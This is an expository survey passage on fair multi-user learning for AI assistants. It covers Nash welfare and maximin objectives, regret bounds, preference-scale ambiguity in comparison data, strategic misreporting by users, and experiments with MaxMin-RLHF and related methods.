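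Most of the exponential growth comes from measuring regret in units of a product. With 40 steps and five people, the product can reach about 100 million, so the regret from an ordinary mistake looks enormous. Dividing every utility by H, so that each runs from 0 to 1, divides the regret by Hⁿ. The upper bound for the Nash product is then nHS√(AT), compared with HS√(AT) for the minimum, so the gap is a factor of n instead of exponential.

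Mandal and Gan's lower bound supports this reading. In their hard example, one hidden action slightly raises the chance of reaching a good state. Everyone receives the same rewards, so the group has no conflict of interest, and finding the action is exactly as hard as it would be for one user. The regret would also be the same if it were measured by the geometric mean.

Rescaling creates the opposite problem, which is easiest to see in bandits, which have no states. In each round the assistant picks one of K options for the whole group, and each person gets a reward between 0 and 1. Safwan Hossain, Evi Micha and Nisarg Shah introduced the Nash welfare version in 2021, measuring regret by the product of people's expected rewards. For n people and T rounds, their best regret bound was K√(nT × min{n, K}), but the algorithm that achieves it has no known efficient implementation. *An Efficient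 Algorithm for Fair Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandit with Low Regret* (Jones, Nguyễn and Nguyen, 2022) gives an efficient algorithm with a bound of √(nKT) + nK.

Jones and colleagues' proof relies partly on the fact that a product of many fractions is tiny. If even an optimistic estimate leaves many people well below 1, the round adds almost nothing to the regret. This makes the guarantee weak for large groups in conflict. Suppose there are ten people and ten options, each worth 1 to a different person and nothing to anyone else. The best policy gives everyone a tenth of the rounds, so its product is 0.1¹⁰, or one ten-billionth. An assistant that served only one person for a million rounds would have a total regret of 0.0001.

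*No-Regret Learning for Fair Multi-Agent Social Welfare Optimization* (Zhang, Deo-Campo Vuong and Luo, 2024) uses the geometric mean instead, which has the same scale as the utilities. The best policy is the same as before, but learning it is slower. The regret bound is K^(2/n) × T^((n−1)/n) + K, and the paper proves that no algorithm can improve on its growth with T. For two people, the bound still grows with the square root of T. For ten, halving the average regret takes about a thousand times as many rounds, compared with four times under a square-root bound.

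The rate is slow because the geometric mean is very steep near zero. In the hard example, everyone except one person gets a reward of 1 whichever option the assistant chooses. The remaining person gets an average reward of K/T from one of the K options and nothing from the others, which is too little for the assistant to find the right option within T rounds. With ten people, five options and 1,000 rounds, this person gets at best 0.005 per round, and 0.001 if the assistant chooses at random. That difference of 0.004, which the person would hardly notice, lowers the geometric mean from 0.59 to 0.50.

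Some of the difficulty is real, and it comes from people whose utility is close to zero. If every policy the assistant considers gives each person at least 0.1, an error of δ in everyone's utility changes the geometric mean by only about 10δ, whatever the size of the group. A guaranteed minimum would therefore make Nash welfare easier to learn as well as protect the worst-off, if the assistant knows from the start how to deliver that minimum.

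Designers also can't assume that rewards stay stable. Zhang and colleagues prove that if rewards can change arbitrarily from round to round, no algorithm can make the average regret approach zero if it sees only the results of the option it chose. In their example, two environments give identical average rewards for each option, but the options tend to succeed in different rounds. The best policy chooses the first option 20% of the time in one environment and 31% in the other, and the assistant can't tell which environment it is in. If it learns afterwards what every option would have given everyone, it can achieve a regret bound of √(KT log T), which doesn't depend on n.

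Two 2026 papers, *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Bandits* and Ahmed and Ghasemi's *Multi-User Dueling Bandits*, still define regret with the Nash product. The second studies the harder case where users only compare options. Regret values in different units aren't directly comparable, so a difference between them may not mean that one objective is harder to learn than another.

### Learning from records

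Most of these algorithms learn by trying actions on the people they serve, and they need a table of states, which a realistic assistant can't keep. A neural network can replace the table, with training adjusting its parameters in the direction that raises the welfare of expected returns. *Variance Reduced Policy Gradient Method for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves, under its assumptions, that the number of samples needed to get within ε of the best policy grows at most as M⁶/ε³ for M objectives. This growth is polynomial rather than exponential, but doubling the group could still multiply the data needed by 64.

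FairDICE (Kim et al., 2025) learns from a fixed set of records, without running experiments. It maximises the welfare of expected returns minus a penalty, which is β times a measure of how far the new policy's occupancy departs from that of the records. The penalty matters because the records contain little evidence about actions that nobody took. The method learns one weight per user, larger for users with lower returns, and estimates how much more or less often each recorded action should occur. It then trains a policy to imitate the records with those adjustments.

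Without the penalty, fixing the final weights in advance can leave many policies tied, as happens with Ana and Ben. Kim and colleagues prove that with the penalty, the same weights lead to a unique policy, the one FairDICE finds. In their two-action example, the Nash policy chooses the first action 58% of the time without a penalty. With the penalty, it chooses that action 66% of the time when β is 1 and the action makes up 70% of the records.

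In their main experiments, Kim and colleagues tested FairDICE on simulated robots with two or three objectives, such as speed and energy use. It matched or beat three other methods that take preference weights as an input, even when the researchers searched for the best weights for each method. FairDICE also seemed to work equally well for almost any β.

Adema, Galliamov and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] FairDICE*, found the cause in the code for the robot tasks, which multiplied two arrays of mismatched shapes and so gave every recorded action the same weight. As a result, the program only imitated its data, and β had no effect. Kim and colleagues confirmed the error. Plain imitation probably looked fair because the data came from robots trained for many different trade-offs, and most of those robots behaved alike.

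With the code corrected, most values of β gave worse results than plain imitation. After tuning, FairDICE performed about as well as imitation on most robot tasks and clearly better on one, a simulated running animal. Adema and colleagues found no pattern that would let a designer choose β in advance. Testing several values requires trying the resulting policies on users, which learning from records was meant to avoid.

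The error didn't affect the small grid worlds, and the results there held up. Adema and colleagues also tried new settings:

- When 80% of the recorded visits in a grid world went to one of three goals, FairDICE was fairer than a policy that maximised the total, but its index of equality peaked at 0.7 to 0.8, compared with about 0.9 for balanced records.
- In a simulated society of 100 people, where groups that have done well get better options later, it came close to a fair policy when the records came from random decisions. It failed when they came from biased ones.
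- In a mining game with images as input, its best Nash score was 4.23, compared with 4.08 for the best policy that maximised the total. These are sums of logarithms over three objectives, so the difference is about 5% in the geometric mean.

The second result is the most worrying for an office assistant. If earlier software worked mainly for Ana, its logs contain little evidence of what it could have done for Ben, and a fair objective can't supply the missing evidence.

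### One network for many compromises

A designer may not want to choose one set of weights before training. Siddique and colleagues train one neural network that takes the weights of a generalised Gini rule as an input, so users can choose among compromises later. Their basic method replaces the weighted sum in an earlier algorithm, Envelope, with the Gini rule. A second version adds running totals to the state, and a third also randomises its actions.

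The example with past rewards of (10, 0) justifies keeping running totals only if the agent maximises expected welfare. The formal objective is instead the welfare of expected returns, which needs no memory. The argument for randomising is sound, because mixing two policies that each favour a different user can give the worse-off user a higher expected return than either policy alone.

They compared the three versions with Envelope and two other methods that learn sets of policies, using five random seeds. The tasks were protecting sea otters and the abalone they eat, gathering three kinds of resource, and choosing advertisements for seven products. The new methods had the highest Gini scores on all three tasks, which is unsurprising because the other methods weren't trained to maximise that score.

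A more neutral test is hypervolume, which measures the range of outcomes that at least one policy in the set matches or beats. The version with both additions scored 24.4 on resource gathering, against 17.5 for Envelope, the best competing method. Its lead was small on the wildlife task, at 2.91 to 2.82, and negligible on advertising, at 10.62 to 10.55 with standard errors or deviations of around 2. It therefore offered fairer policies without giving up much variety.

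## How can the assistant learn what each user wants from comparisons?

Most algorithms for optimising these objectives start with everyone's rewards as numbers, but few people could say that a week of help is worth 10 to them. They find it easier to say which of two plans they prefer. An assistant can show Ana and Ben pairs of options, record their choices, and fit a separate reward function to each person's. But comparisons don't reveal where zero lies on a person's utility scale or how large its unit is, and some welfare objectives depend on this information.

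### The missing zero

The Bradley–Terry model predicts Ben's choices from the difference between two rewards, d = r(y) − r(y′). He chooses y with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), which is 73% if y is worth 1 more to him than y′ and 88% if it is worth 2 more. Adding a constant c to all of his rewards does not change these differences, so comparison data cannot determine c.

Suppose the fitted utilities are 10x for Ana and 4(1 − x) + c for Ben, where x is Ana's share of the week and c is a constant. Maximin equalises the two utilities, so x = (4 + c)/14, while Nash welfare maximises their product, so x = (4 + c)/8.

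| Constant added to Ben's rewards | Ana's share under the sum | Under maximin | Under Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 100% | 14% | 25% |
| 0 | 100% | 29% | 50% |
| 2 | 100% | 43% | 75% |

Statisticians usually set the zero point of the scores by convention. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026), for example, makes the scores of all the options add up to zero. This doesn't affect predictions of choices, but in a welfare objective it makes the average option in the data each person's fallback. If the data include many options that are terrible for Ben, his average is low, so an ordinary week counts as a large gain for him.

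A better solution is to choose a fallback policy π₀ and measure each person's gain, Uᵢ(π) − Uᵢ(π₀). The constant appears in both terms and cancels. If the fallback is an idle assistant, Ben's fitted utility for it is c, so his gain is 4(1 − x) whatever the value of c. Maximising Nash welfare then gives the Nash bargaining solution, and maximin equalises gains.

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) use a coin toss between two responses as the fallback. If one response is worth 3 more to Ben than the other and the model picks it 90% of the time, his welfare is 3 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 1.2. Negative welfare means he would do better with the coin toss. When they fitted preferences for 2,387 annotators of language model responses, maximising total welfare left some annotators below zero.

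Subtracting the fallback works only if Ben's comparisons link it to the other options. *ResponseRank* (2025) points out that fitted utilities are comparable only between items that the training comparisons connect. If Ben compares coding answers with each other and recipes with each other, but never a coding answer with a recipe, each topic's utilities include a separate unknown constant. The assistant then needs a fallback response for each topic.

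### The missing unit

Choices also don't separate how much someone cares from how consistently they choose. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) expresses what the data determine as a person's reward weights divided by a "temperature", which is higher for people whose choices are more erratic, so doubling both leaves the predicted choices unchanged. If the designer sets everyone's temperature to 1, two options differ by one unit of utility when a person picks the better one 73% of the time.

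Suppose Ana answers hastily, with a temperature of 5, and Ben answers carefully, with a temperature of 1. Their fitted gains are then 2x and 4(1 − x). Because of Ana's haste, maximising the sum gives Ben the whole week, and maximin gives Ana 67% of it instead of 29%. The Nash bargaining solution still gives each of them half.

*The Missing Coefficients* fixes the scale by making each person's reward weights add up to 1, which lets the data determine the temperature. This is still a convention, and it treats everyone as having the same total concern to spread across the qualities of a response, which may not be true.

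The Nash bargaining solution and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule suit comparison data unusually well because neither depends on the zero or unit of each user's utility scale. Both still depend on the shape of each utility function, which the Bradley–Terry model infers from how often people choose each option. Nash's theory uses utilities that describe choices between gambles, and these may not match the ones inferred by the Bradley–Terry model. An assistant could check by asking about gambles, such as whether Ben prefers half the week for certain or a coin toss for all of it.

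The model may also fit badly, or fit well for the wrong reason. Under the model, if Ben chooses A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, he must choose A over C 88% of the time. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that a reward function can fit a person's choices exactly only if they pass this kind of test around every loop of comparisons. Choices driven by a steady habit, such as picking concise answers or familiar formats, also pass. The fitted reward then includes the habit, and it ranks options in the wrong order where the habit outweighs Ben's considered view.

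### Keeping each party's feedback separate

An assistant can fit one reward model to everyone's comparisons or a separate one for each party (a person or a group). *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* gives an example in which a single model can lead to a worse choice. Half the population values options A, B and C at 1, 1/2 and 0, and the other half values them at 0, 1/2 and 1. Every pooled comparison splits 50–50, so a single reward model rates the three options equally. The assistant may then pick A or C by chance, which leaves half the people with nothing. With separate models, both maximin and the Nash product select B, which gives everyone 1/2.

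Comparisons don't fix the zero point of each group's rewards, and moving it can change the result. Adding 1 to the first group's rewards makes them 2, 1.5 and 1 without changing anyone's comparisons. The products for A, B and C are then 0, 0.75 and 1, and the minimums are 0, 0.5 and 1, so both objectives choose C, which the first group likes least. The example also relies on ruling out lotteries, since under the original rewards a fair coin toss between A and C gives everyone an expected 1/2, the same as B. The paper's guarantees for its reward-based method cover only policies that don't randomise.

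To set the zero point of the rewards, the paper assumes that party m's reward for response a to prompt s is θₘ · φ(s, a) + C₀. Here φ(s, a) is a list of d features, θₘ is the party's list of weights on them, and C₀ is a constant that is the same for every party and large enough to make every reward positive. C₀ cancels when two responses are compared, but according to the paper, different values of it can lead to different policies.

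The choice of C₀ can decide the outcome. If we add the same constant C to Ana's and Ben's utilities, the Nash product is largest at x = 0.5 + 0.075C, so Ana gets the whole week once C reaches about 6.7. If the features are the two people's shares of the week, the paper's condition requires C₀ to be above 10. The Nash objective would then give Ana everything, just as maximizing the sum does. When the constant is large, one extra unit of utility is almost the same percentage gain for everyone, so maximizing the product is nearly the same as maximizing the sum.

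The bargaining version, described in an appendix, avoids this problem by subtracting a separate zero point for each party. But it allows gains close to zero, where the geometric mean is very steep, so small errors in the estimates matter more.

The paper's other main assumption is that people's tastes have something in common. Each θₘ is a mixture of r patterns that all parties share, with r much smaller than d. In the paper's simulation, which has 24 parties, 24 features and three patterns, the model has about 144 numbers to estimate instead of 576. The method has four steps:

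1. Fit the shared patterns and each party's mixture to all the comparisons together, keeping track of who made each one.
2. Build a confidence set for each party, containing the weights that are still plausible given the data.
3. Score each policy by its welfare under the least favourable weights in those sets.
4. Choose the policy with the highest score.

The third step is deliberately pessimistic. If the data contain few comparisons of a certain kind of response, the confidence sets for that kind are wide, and a policy that relies on such responses gets a low score.

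With M parties and n comparisons from each, the chosen policy's welfare falls short of the best by at most a constant times

C* √((r² + d r² (log d)/M + log(M/δ)) / n),

with probability at least 1 − δ. C* is larger when the data say less about the responses that the best policy would give. Quadrupling the comparisons halves the bound, and adding parties makes the shared patterns easier to learn. The same bound holds for the average, the minimum and the geometric mean. The paper also proves that no method can guarantee a shortfall that grows more slowly than C*√(r/n), so with many parties, and leaving logarithms aside, the method is within a factor of about √r of the best possible.

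In the simulation, the parties formed three groups with different tastes, and half the parties supplied twice as many comparisons as the rest. The joint method lost less Nash welfare than fitting each party separately, at every sample size from 150 to 3,000. Two pooled models still lost substantial Nash welfare no matter how much data they had, even when every party counted equally. The simulated people followed the model's assumptions exactly, so real feedback would be a harder test. The theory also assumes that the assistant knows which party made each comparison and that everyone answers honestly.

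Some preferences are cyclic, so no reward function fits them. For these, the paper averages the parties' preference probabilities and then, as in Nash learning, looks for a randomised policy that no other policy beats.

### When asking is costly

That theory applies to data that already exist. Ahmed and Ghasemi instead study an assistant that has to learn while it serves people, for example by choosing the background music in a shared office. In each round it plays two of K options, and each of D users says which they preferred. The users' experience in each round also counts towards their welfare.

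To get utilities from these answers, Ahmed and Ghasemi assume that each user has a favourite, which beats every other option more than half the time. An option's score for that user is twice its probability of beating the favourite. The favourite scores 1, and an option that never beats it scores 0. The assistant then looks for the mix of options with the largest product of the users' expected scores.

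This sets the zero point without a fallback, but the scores still depend on how consistently people choose. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an option worth 1 less than the favourite scores 0.54. If the same user chose twice as consistently, that option would score 0.24. A user who chooses more consistently therefore seems to lose more from every compromise.

Learning these scores can mean giving the other users options they dislike. Suppose Ben's favourite music is death metal and nobody else can stand it. To find out how he rates jazz, the assistant has to play jazz against death metal, which is worth nothing to the others. Ahmed and Ghasemi prove that in the hardest cases, any algorithm's total regret over T rounds grows at least as fast as T^(2/3) × min(K, D)^(1/3). With a single set of preferences, the regret of standard algorithms grows only with log T.

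The exponent comes from a trade-off. Suppose the assistant has to find the best of m similar options, and the only difference is a margin of ε in Ben's preferences. Finding it takes roughly m/ε² tests against his favourite, each of which wastes a round for the others. If the assistant doesn't find it, the loss is about ε per round, or εT in total. The two losses are equal when ε = (m/T)^(1/3), and each is then m^(1/3) T^(2/3). At this rate, halving the average regret takes eight times as many rounds.

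The burden would largely disappear if people could compare options without experiencing them. Ben can probably say whether he prefers jazz to death metal without hearing either, but he may be less sure about two unfamiliar ways of organising a project.

Ahmed and Ghasemi propose two algorithms. Both begin with a tournament that finds every user's favourite, using each comparison to update their estimates for all the users. Fair-Explore-Then-Commit next compares every option with each favourite a set number of times, calculates the best mix and keeps to it. Fair-ε-Greedy plays the mix that currently looks best but continues to test other pairs, less and less often. It needs more computation, but it can recover from poor early estimates. The regret of both grows as T^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors and the regret from finding the favourites.

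In simulations with ten users and ten options, Fair-Explore-Then-Commit gave the worst-off user 50% more welfare than the best version that maximised the sum, while average welfare was 3% lower. Picking a random user each round and playing that person's favourite option was slightly better for the worst-off user, but average welfare fell by another 9%. The results were similar with 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, which the researchers grouped into five or ten "users". With ten groups, the random rule was again slightly better for the worst-off.

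### Whose feedback to collect

Developers often save money by having a language model guess what people would prefer. The guesses are more accurate for some people than for others, so even a fair objective may use poor estimates of what certain users want. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, study how to divide a limited number of human labels among people when a model predicts the rest.

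One approach gives each person a utility that measures how accurately the labels represent them. The utility is 1 minus the average squared error, where a human label counts as having no error. It has a definite zero and unit, so it avoids the problems with reward scales. But it measures how well the training data represent someone, not how well the assistant will treat them.

A welfare function then combines these utilities. It belongs to the same family as the sum, Nash welfare and the minimum, with optional extra weight for a target group. The method, Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition, repeatedly requests the label with the largest estimated welfare gain, which is roughly

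(expected reduction in error) × (the person's weight) × (the person's current utility + 0.5)^(−α),

where α is the aversion to inequality and 0.5 is a constant that Ding and colleagues add to every utility. Three larger language models supply the estimate of the error. Suppose the cheap model gives an 80% chance that Ben prefers a certain response. If the larger models put the chance at 40% on average, the expected squared error is 0.40, compared with 0.16 if they agreed with the cheap model. Taking the best label at each step maximises the estimated welfare exactly, because each label helps only one person and each person's gains diminish.

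Ding and colleagues tested the method on collections of fictional people with synthetic preferences, obtaining true labels for 20% of the comparisons. On the four main collections, average accuracy rose from about 82% to 90%, and accuracy for the worst-represented tenth rose from about 77% to 87%. Choosing which comparisons to label at random gave about 85% and 82%, respectively.

Most of this improvement came from finding the model's mistakes rather than from aversion to inequality. With equal weights, raising α from 0 to 6 improved accuracy for the worst-represented tenth by less than 0.3 percentage points. Doubling the weight of a target group, which made up a tenth of the population, had a much larger effect. At α = 0, the target group received more than a third of the labels and its accuracy rose by 9 to 10 points, while accuracy fell for the worst-represented people.

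Models trained on the selected labels achieved 75% to 86% of the average improvement that a full set of true labels would have brought. But in the two collections where the researchers varied the welfare settings, switching among four of them changed each measure of the trained model by at most 0.13 points. Looking for people whom the model misrepresents seems to matter more than which welfare function developers use.

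### Reasons to misreport

People may stop answering honestly once they know that their answers affect what they get, and which lies benefit them depends on the objective. The table shows how many of the 40 hours Ben receives if Ana is honest and the true fallback is an idle assistant. Maximin and Nash bargaining both use gains over the reported fallback.

| What Ben reports | Sum | Maximin | Nash bargaining |
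|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 0 | 28.6 | 20 |
| Utilities three times too high | 40 | 18.2 | 20 |
| Utilities half their true size | 0 | 33.3 | 20 |
| A false fallback worth 1 to him | 0 | 31.4 | 25 |

Ben can exaggerate without reversing any of his preferences. In the Bradley–Terry model, he triples his inferred utilities by picking the better option 95% of the time instead of his natural 73%. To look badly off under maximin, he can answer more erratically and pick it only 62% of the time. To invent a fallback, he has to claim that he would rather use an assistant of his own than have up to 10 hours of the shared one.

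Users can also manipulate Nash bargaining by lying about the shape of their utility functions. If Ben's true utility is 4√(1 − x), he can raise his share from 13 hours and 20 minutes to 20 hours by claiming that every hour is worth the same. But if he claims that each extra hour is worth more than the one before, the Nash solution is a coin toss for the whole week, which gives him an average utility of 2, less than the 2.3 he gets by being honest.

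In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) call a method strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. They prove that neither MaxMin-RLHF, which applies maximin to language models, nor the method from *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, when it maximises the sum, is strategyproof.

The examples use responses with two qualities, say detail and warmth. Response A has 1/2 of each, and response B has 3/4 of the detail and no warmth. Ana cares only about detail and Ben only about warmth. If both are honest, the assistant chooses A because its total is higher, 1 against 3/4, and Ana gets 1/2. If she pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes detail, A appears to be worth 0 to her and its total falls to 1/2, so the assistant chooses B and she gets 3/4. The same lie works under maximin if Ben cares about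 both qualities equally, because A again seems to be worth 0 to her.

One dishonest person can also reduce total welfare from nearly the maximum to nearly zero. In another of their examples, everyone else benefits from one response, but the liar slightly prefers a second response that is useless to the others. The liar gets the second response chosen by claiming to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody. This works only if the method accepts a claim as strong as everyone else's preferences combined. A cap on the strength of claims would prevent this, but a fair cap needs the common unit that comparisons don't provide.

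Ordinary pooled RLHF can be safer in one special case. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that it acts like a vote on each question if people always choose the option they prefer and the training questions match those the model will face. Their proof assumes that utilities are linear in a fixed set of features. In such a vote, a false answer can only move the result away from what the person giving it wants. But the vote ignores strength of preference, so many people's mild preferences can override one person's urgent need.

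Some loss of this kind is unavoidable. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k people, any strategyproof method can end up with as little as 1/k of the best possible total, even with unlimited data. Suppose ten colleagues each have a different favourite plan, worth 1 to them and nothing to the others, and all share a second choice worth 0.99 to each. The second choice gives a total of 9.9, but following one person's favourite, even if that person is chosen at random, gives 1. The proof relies on theorems by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite, which imply that a voting rule nobody can manipulate must follow a single voter, consider only two options, or choose at random among rules of these kinds.

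These are worst cases, and the proofs don't show how often people will lie. Paid annotators who never use the finished model have little reason to lie. Ana and Ben have more reason, because each supplies half the data and will use the model themselves.

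## Does training a language model for its worst-off group work?

The best-known attempt to apply maximin to language models is MaxMin-RLHF (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024). It sorts the people who give feedback into groups, then keeps training the model for whichever group it currently serves worst. In the paper's tests, this helped minorities with almost no harm to majorities. The tests were small, however, and the outcome depends heavily on how the groups are defined.

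### Why a pooled reward model fails a minority

Suppose 80% of the people giving feedback belong to one group and 20% to another. The larger group chooses the first of two responses 90% of the time, and the smaller group chooses it 10% of the time. In the pooled data, the first response wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of comparisons. A single reward model that fits these data predicts 74% for everyone, which is 16 percentage points too low for the majority and 64 points too high for the minority.

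Chakraborty and colleagues turn this into a theorem. They measure how far apart two groups' preferences are by total variation distance, which for a single pair of responses is the difference between the groups' choice probabilities, here 0.8. Let η be a group's share of the population. Let ε measure how distinctive the group is: its distance from some reference group, minus the largest distance between the reference group and any other group. If rewards are linear in features of length at most D, the parameters of the pooled reward differ from the group's own by at least

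ε(1 − η) / (4D).

With two groups, ε is the distance between them, so the bound is four times as large for the 20% group as for the 80% group.

The theorem then converts this error into a loss for the group, called the alignment gap, which is how much better the group would do with a language model trained on its reward alone. The published lower bound is proportional to ε(1 − η)/(β²D²), where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. The proof squares the reward error, so ε(1 − η) should also be squared in the formula. The correction weakens the bound, but the gap still grows as a group becomes smaller or more distinctive. The proof also assumes that the pooled reward model reproduces the pooled choice frequencies exactly, which a Bradley–Terry model usually can't do when the groups differ.

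Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result for RLHF with a single reward, but its benchmark is a model made for one group, and any shared model falls short of that when groups want different things. The theorem shows that pooling causes some loss, and experiments are needed to measure how much of it maximin recovers.

### Finding the groups and training for the worst-off

MaxMin-RLHF first learns the groups and their rewards, then trains the language model:

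1. Choose the number of groups and start with one reward model for each.
2. Assign each person to the group whose reward model gives the highest probability to all of that person's choices.
3. Retrain each reward model on the comparisons made by the people in its group.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the groups settle.
5. Estimate each group's average reward under the current language model and find the lowest.
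6. Update the language model to raise that group's reward, with the usual penalty for drifting from the original model.
7. Repeat steps 5 and 6.

Steps 2 to 4 are a form of expectation-maximisation, a standard way to fit a model when some of the data is missing, in this case each person's group. The method doesn't need group labels, but it does need a record of which comparisons came from the same person. Steps 5 to 7 implement the game over weights that underlies maximin, with all the weight on the worst-off group in each round.

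Step 5 has a weakness because comparisons don't determine the zero point of any group's reward scale. *MPO* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2025) warns that if one reward function is lower than the others for every response, maximin will largely ignore the others. A group could then control the training because of an arbitrary constant in its reward model.

### What the experiments found

Chakraborty and colleagues began with GPT-2, an early, very small language model, which they trained to write film reviews. In the feedback, 80% of comparisons favoured positive reviews and 20% favoured short ones. Ordinary RLHF with one reward model produced reviews that were very positive but long, while maximin training produced reviews that were both positive and short.

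Judging by their comparisons, the majority cared little about length and the minority cared little about tone, so one review could please everybody. The test shows that pooling can neglect a minority even when helping it would require very little compromise from the majority. When Wang and colleagues ran a similar test with the newer Llama 3.2-3B, the pooled model neglected positive tone instead, so group size may not be the only thing that determines whose preference loses out.

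The larger experiments used Tulu2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, and three pairs of groups with opposite tastes. GPT-4 served as the annotators, following a one-sentence description of each group's taste. In the first pair, one group wanted answers that a primary school pupil could easily understand, and the other wanted answers that only a PhD student in the field could understand.

For this pair, Chakraborty and colleagues measured how often a pooled reward model gave the higher score to the response a group preferred. With equal numbers in both groups, its accuracy for the group that later became the minority was 0.704. This fell to 0.488 when the other group was twice as large, 0.452 at 6:1 and 0.42 at 10:1. Accuracy for the majority stayed at about 0.72 at all three unequal ratios. Most of the drop came at 2:1, when the minority was still a third of the population. This makes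 sense because accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, and even a modest majority can determine which one does when the two groups clearly disagree.

Finally, they trained language models and had GPT-4 compare the models' answers with those of the original Tulu2-7B. Each cell below gives the win rate for the majority, then the minority, in per cent.

| What the majority and minority wanted | Maximin | Pooled, 1:1 | Pooled, 2:1 | Pooled, 6:1 | Pooled, 10:1 |
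|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple or expert answers | 57.5 / 60.0 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 57.8 / 44.0 | 54.8 / 48.0 | 55.1 / 45.1 |
| Concise or detailed answers | 54.5 / 56.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 55.6 / 51.7 | 52.1 / 49.4 | 54.0 / 46.0 |
| Friendly or unfriendly answers | 57.8 / 55.6 | 55.9 / 52.6 | 55.6 / 48.9 | 58.1 / 46.7 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

The minority did better with maximin in all 12 comparisons, by 2 to 16 points. The majority did better without it in three of the nine unequal cases (2:1 in the first two rows and 6:1 in the third), by about one point at most.

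Each win rate comes from only 50 prompts, so its standard error is about seven points and most of the individual differences could be chance. Their consistent direction is better evidence, but it is weakened because all four comparisons in each row use the same maximin model.

Part of the pooled models' disadvantage may also come from the training data. The clustering experiment had 60 users, 30 from each group, and the maximin models seem to have learned from this balanced feedback, while the pooled models in the last three columns learned from unbalanced feedback. The fairest comparison is therefore with the 1:1 column, where maximin still did better for both groups in every row, but by only 0.8 to 8 points. The clustering sorted every user correctly after four rounds, which is encouraging, but at 10:1 the minority would be five or six people out of 60 and much harder to find.

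Both groups in the first row liked the maximin model, which is also odd because no answer can be easy for a child and intelligible only to a specialist. Perhaps training improved the answers in ways that both simulated groups rewarded. GPT-4 both generated the preferences and judged the results, so the experiment mainly shows that the method can satisfy two opposed groups as simulated by GPT-4. Real users are less consistent and rarely divide into two groups.

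### Mixing models that already exist

Much of the work that followed balances goals such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humour instead of groups of people. The mathematics is nearly the same, but the moral argument for maximin doesn't apply. A model that scores poorly on humour doesn't necessarily leave anyone badly off, and people who value all three goals may not value them equally.

Wang and colleagues' method, Mixing Preference Optimization (MPO), avoids most of the cost of maximin training. It starts with a separate language model for each goal and combines their probabilities:

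π(y | x) ∝ π₁(y | x)^λ₁ × … × π_K(y | x)^λ_K

Here x is the prompt, y is a response, and the weights λ add up to 1. Suppose one model gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 89%, 1% and 10%, and another gives them 1%, 89% and 10%. With equal weights, the combined model gives C a probability of 35% and the other two 33% each. Multiplying the probabilities favours a response that is reasonably likely under both models over one that is very unlikely under either. The method finds the weights by sampling responses from the original model, with no further reinforcement learning.

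Wang and colleagues make the rewards comparable by subtracting from each one the best score that a model trained on that reward alone can reach, counting the penalty for drift. This cancels any arbitrary constant in a reward, but it also changes the objective. Maximising the lowest adjusted score means minimising the largest shortfall from anyone's best result, which is Savage's minimax regret rule. For Ana and Ben's week, that rule gives Ana more hours than Ben, while maximin on the original utilities gives her fewer.

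MPO was tested on Qwen 2.5-7B with three goals, helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 compared each trained model with the original, and the table gives each model's lowest win rate among the three goals.

| Method | Weak penalty for drift (β = 0.1) | Strong penalty (β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| MPO | 46.3% | 53.1% |
| Reward Soups | 44.8% | 50.0% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 44.6% | 46.1% |

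Reward Soups only averages the parameters of the separate models, yet it did at least as well as MaxMin-RLHF on the measure that maximin is supposed to improve. With the weak penalty, all three methods made the model less helpful than the original. MPO's advantage is clearer under the strong penalty, and MPO takes much less compute to train. However, it has to keep every separate model in memory and assumes that someone has already sorted the annotators by preference.

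*Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) covers the whole family of objectives from the sum to the minimum. The designer sets a target, such as a utility of at least 2.86 for both Ana and Ben. At each step, the method finds the point nearest to the average so far that meets the target, and uses the direction towards it as a set of weights. A week spent entirely on Ana's tasks gives (10, 0), which falls short only for Ben, so the next step puts all the weight on him and gives (0, 4). The average is now (5, 2), still too low for Ben, so he gets the next step too. Over many steps, the average approaches (2.86, 2.86).

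Each step only has to maximise a weighted sum, which is easy if the designer already has a model for each goal. The best policy for a weighted sum has the same product form as MPO's. Xiong and Singh prove that the average shortfall from the best policy shrinks towards zero as the steps continue. The designer has to choose the target carefully, because aiming for an impossible one can miss the maximin split. For example, if the designer asks for 4 each, the closest feasible result is about (3.45, 2.62).

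Their method can also represent groups of people. Each goal has the same rewards for everyone, but groups give the goals different weights, which the method can estimate from how often each goal comes up in the group's feedback. The designer can then look for a result that meets every group's target, or minimise a combined measure of how far the result is from each target. This seems to describe users better than treating each goal as a party, since most people care about both helpfulness and safety but disagree about how much each matters.

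### Bargaining and leniency during training

Nash-MTL, which Navon and colleagues devised for networks with several tasks, chooses each training update by Nash bargaining between the objectives. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* compares it with eight other ways of combining rewards for language models. The bargaining parties are again goals, which for mathematics problems are correct answers, clear steps and short responses.

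Bargaining didn't reliably protect the hardest goal. On two small Qwen2.5 models, accuracy rose and then fell by at least 0.10 under Nash-MTL and seven of the eight other methods, while responses became shorter. Under the remaining method, the models barely learned. On Qwen3-1.7B, only the plain equal-weight sum showed this kind of interference, so the choice of model mattered at least as much as the choice of objective.

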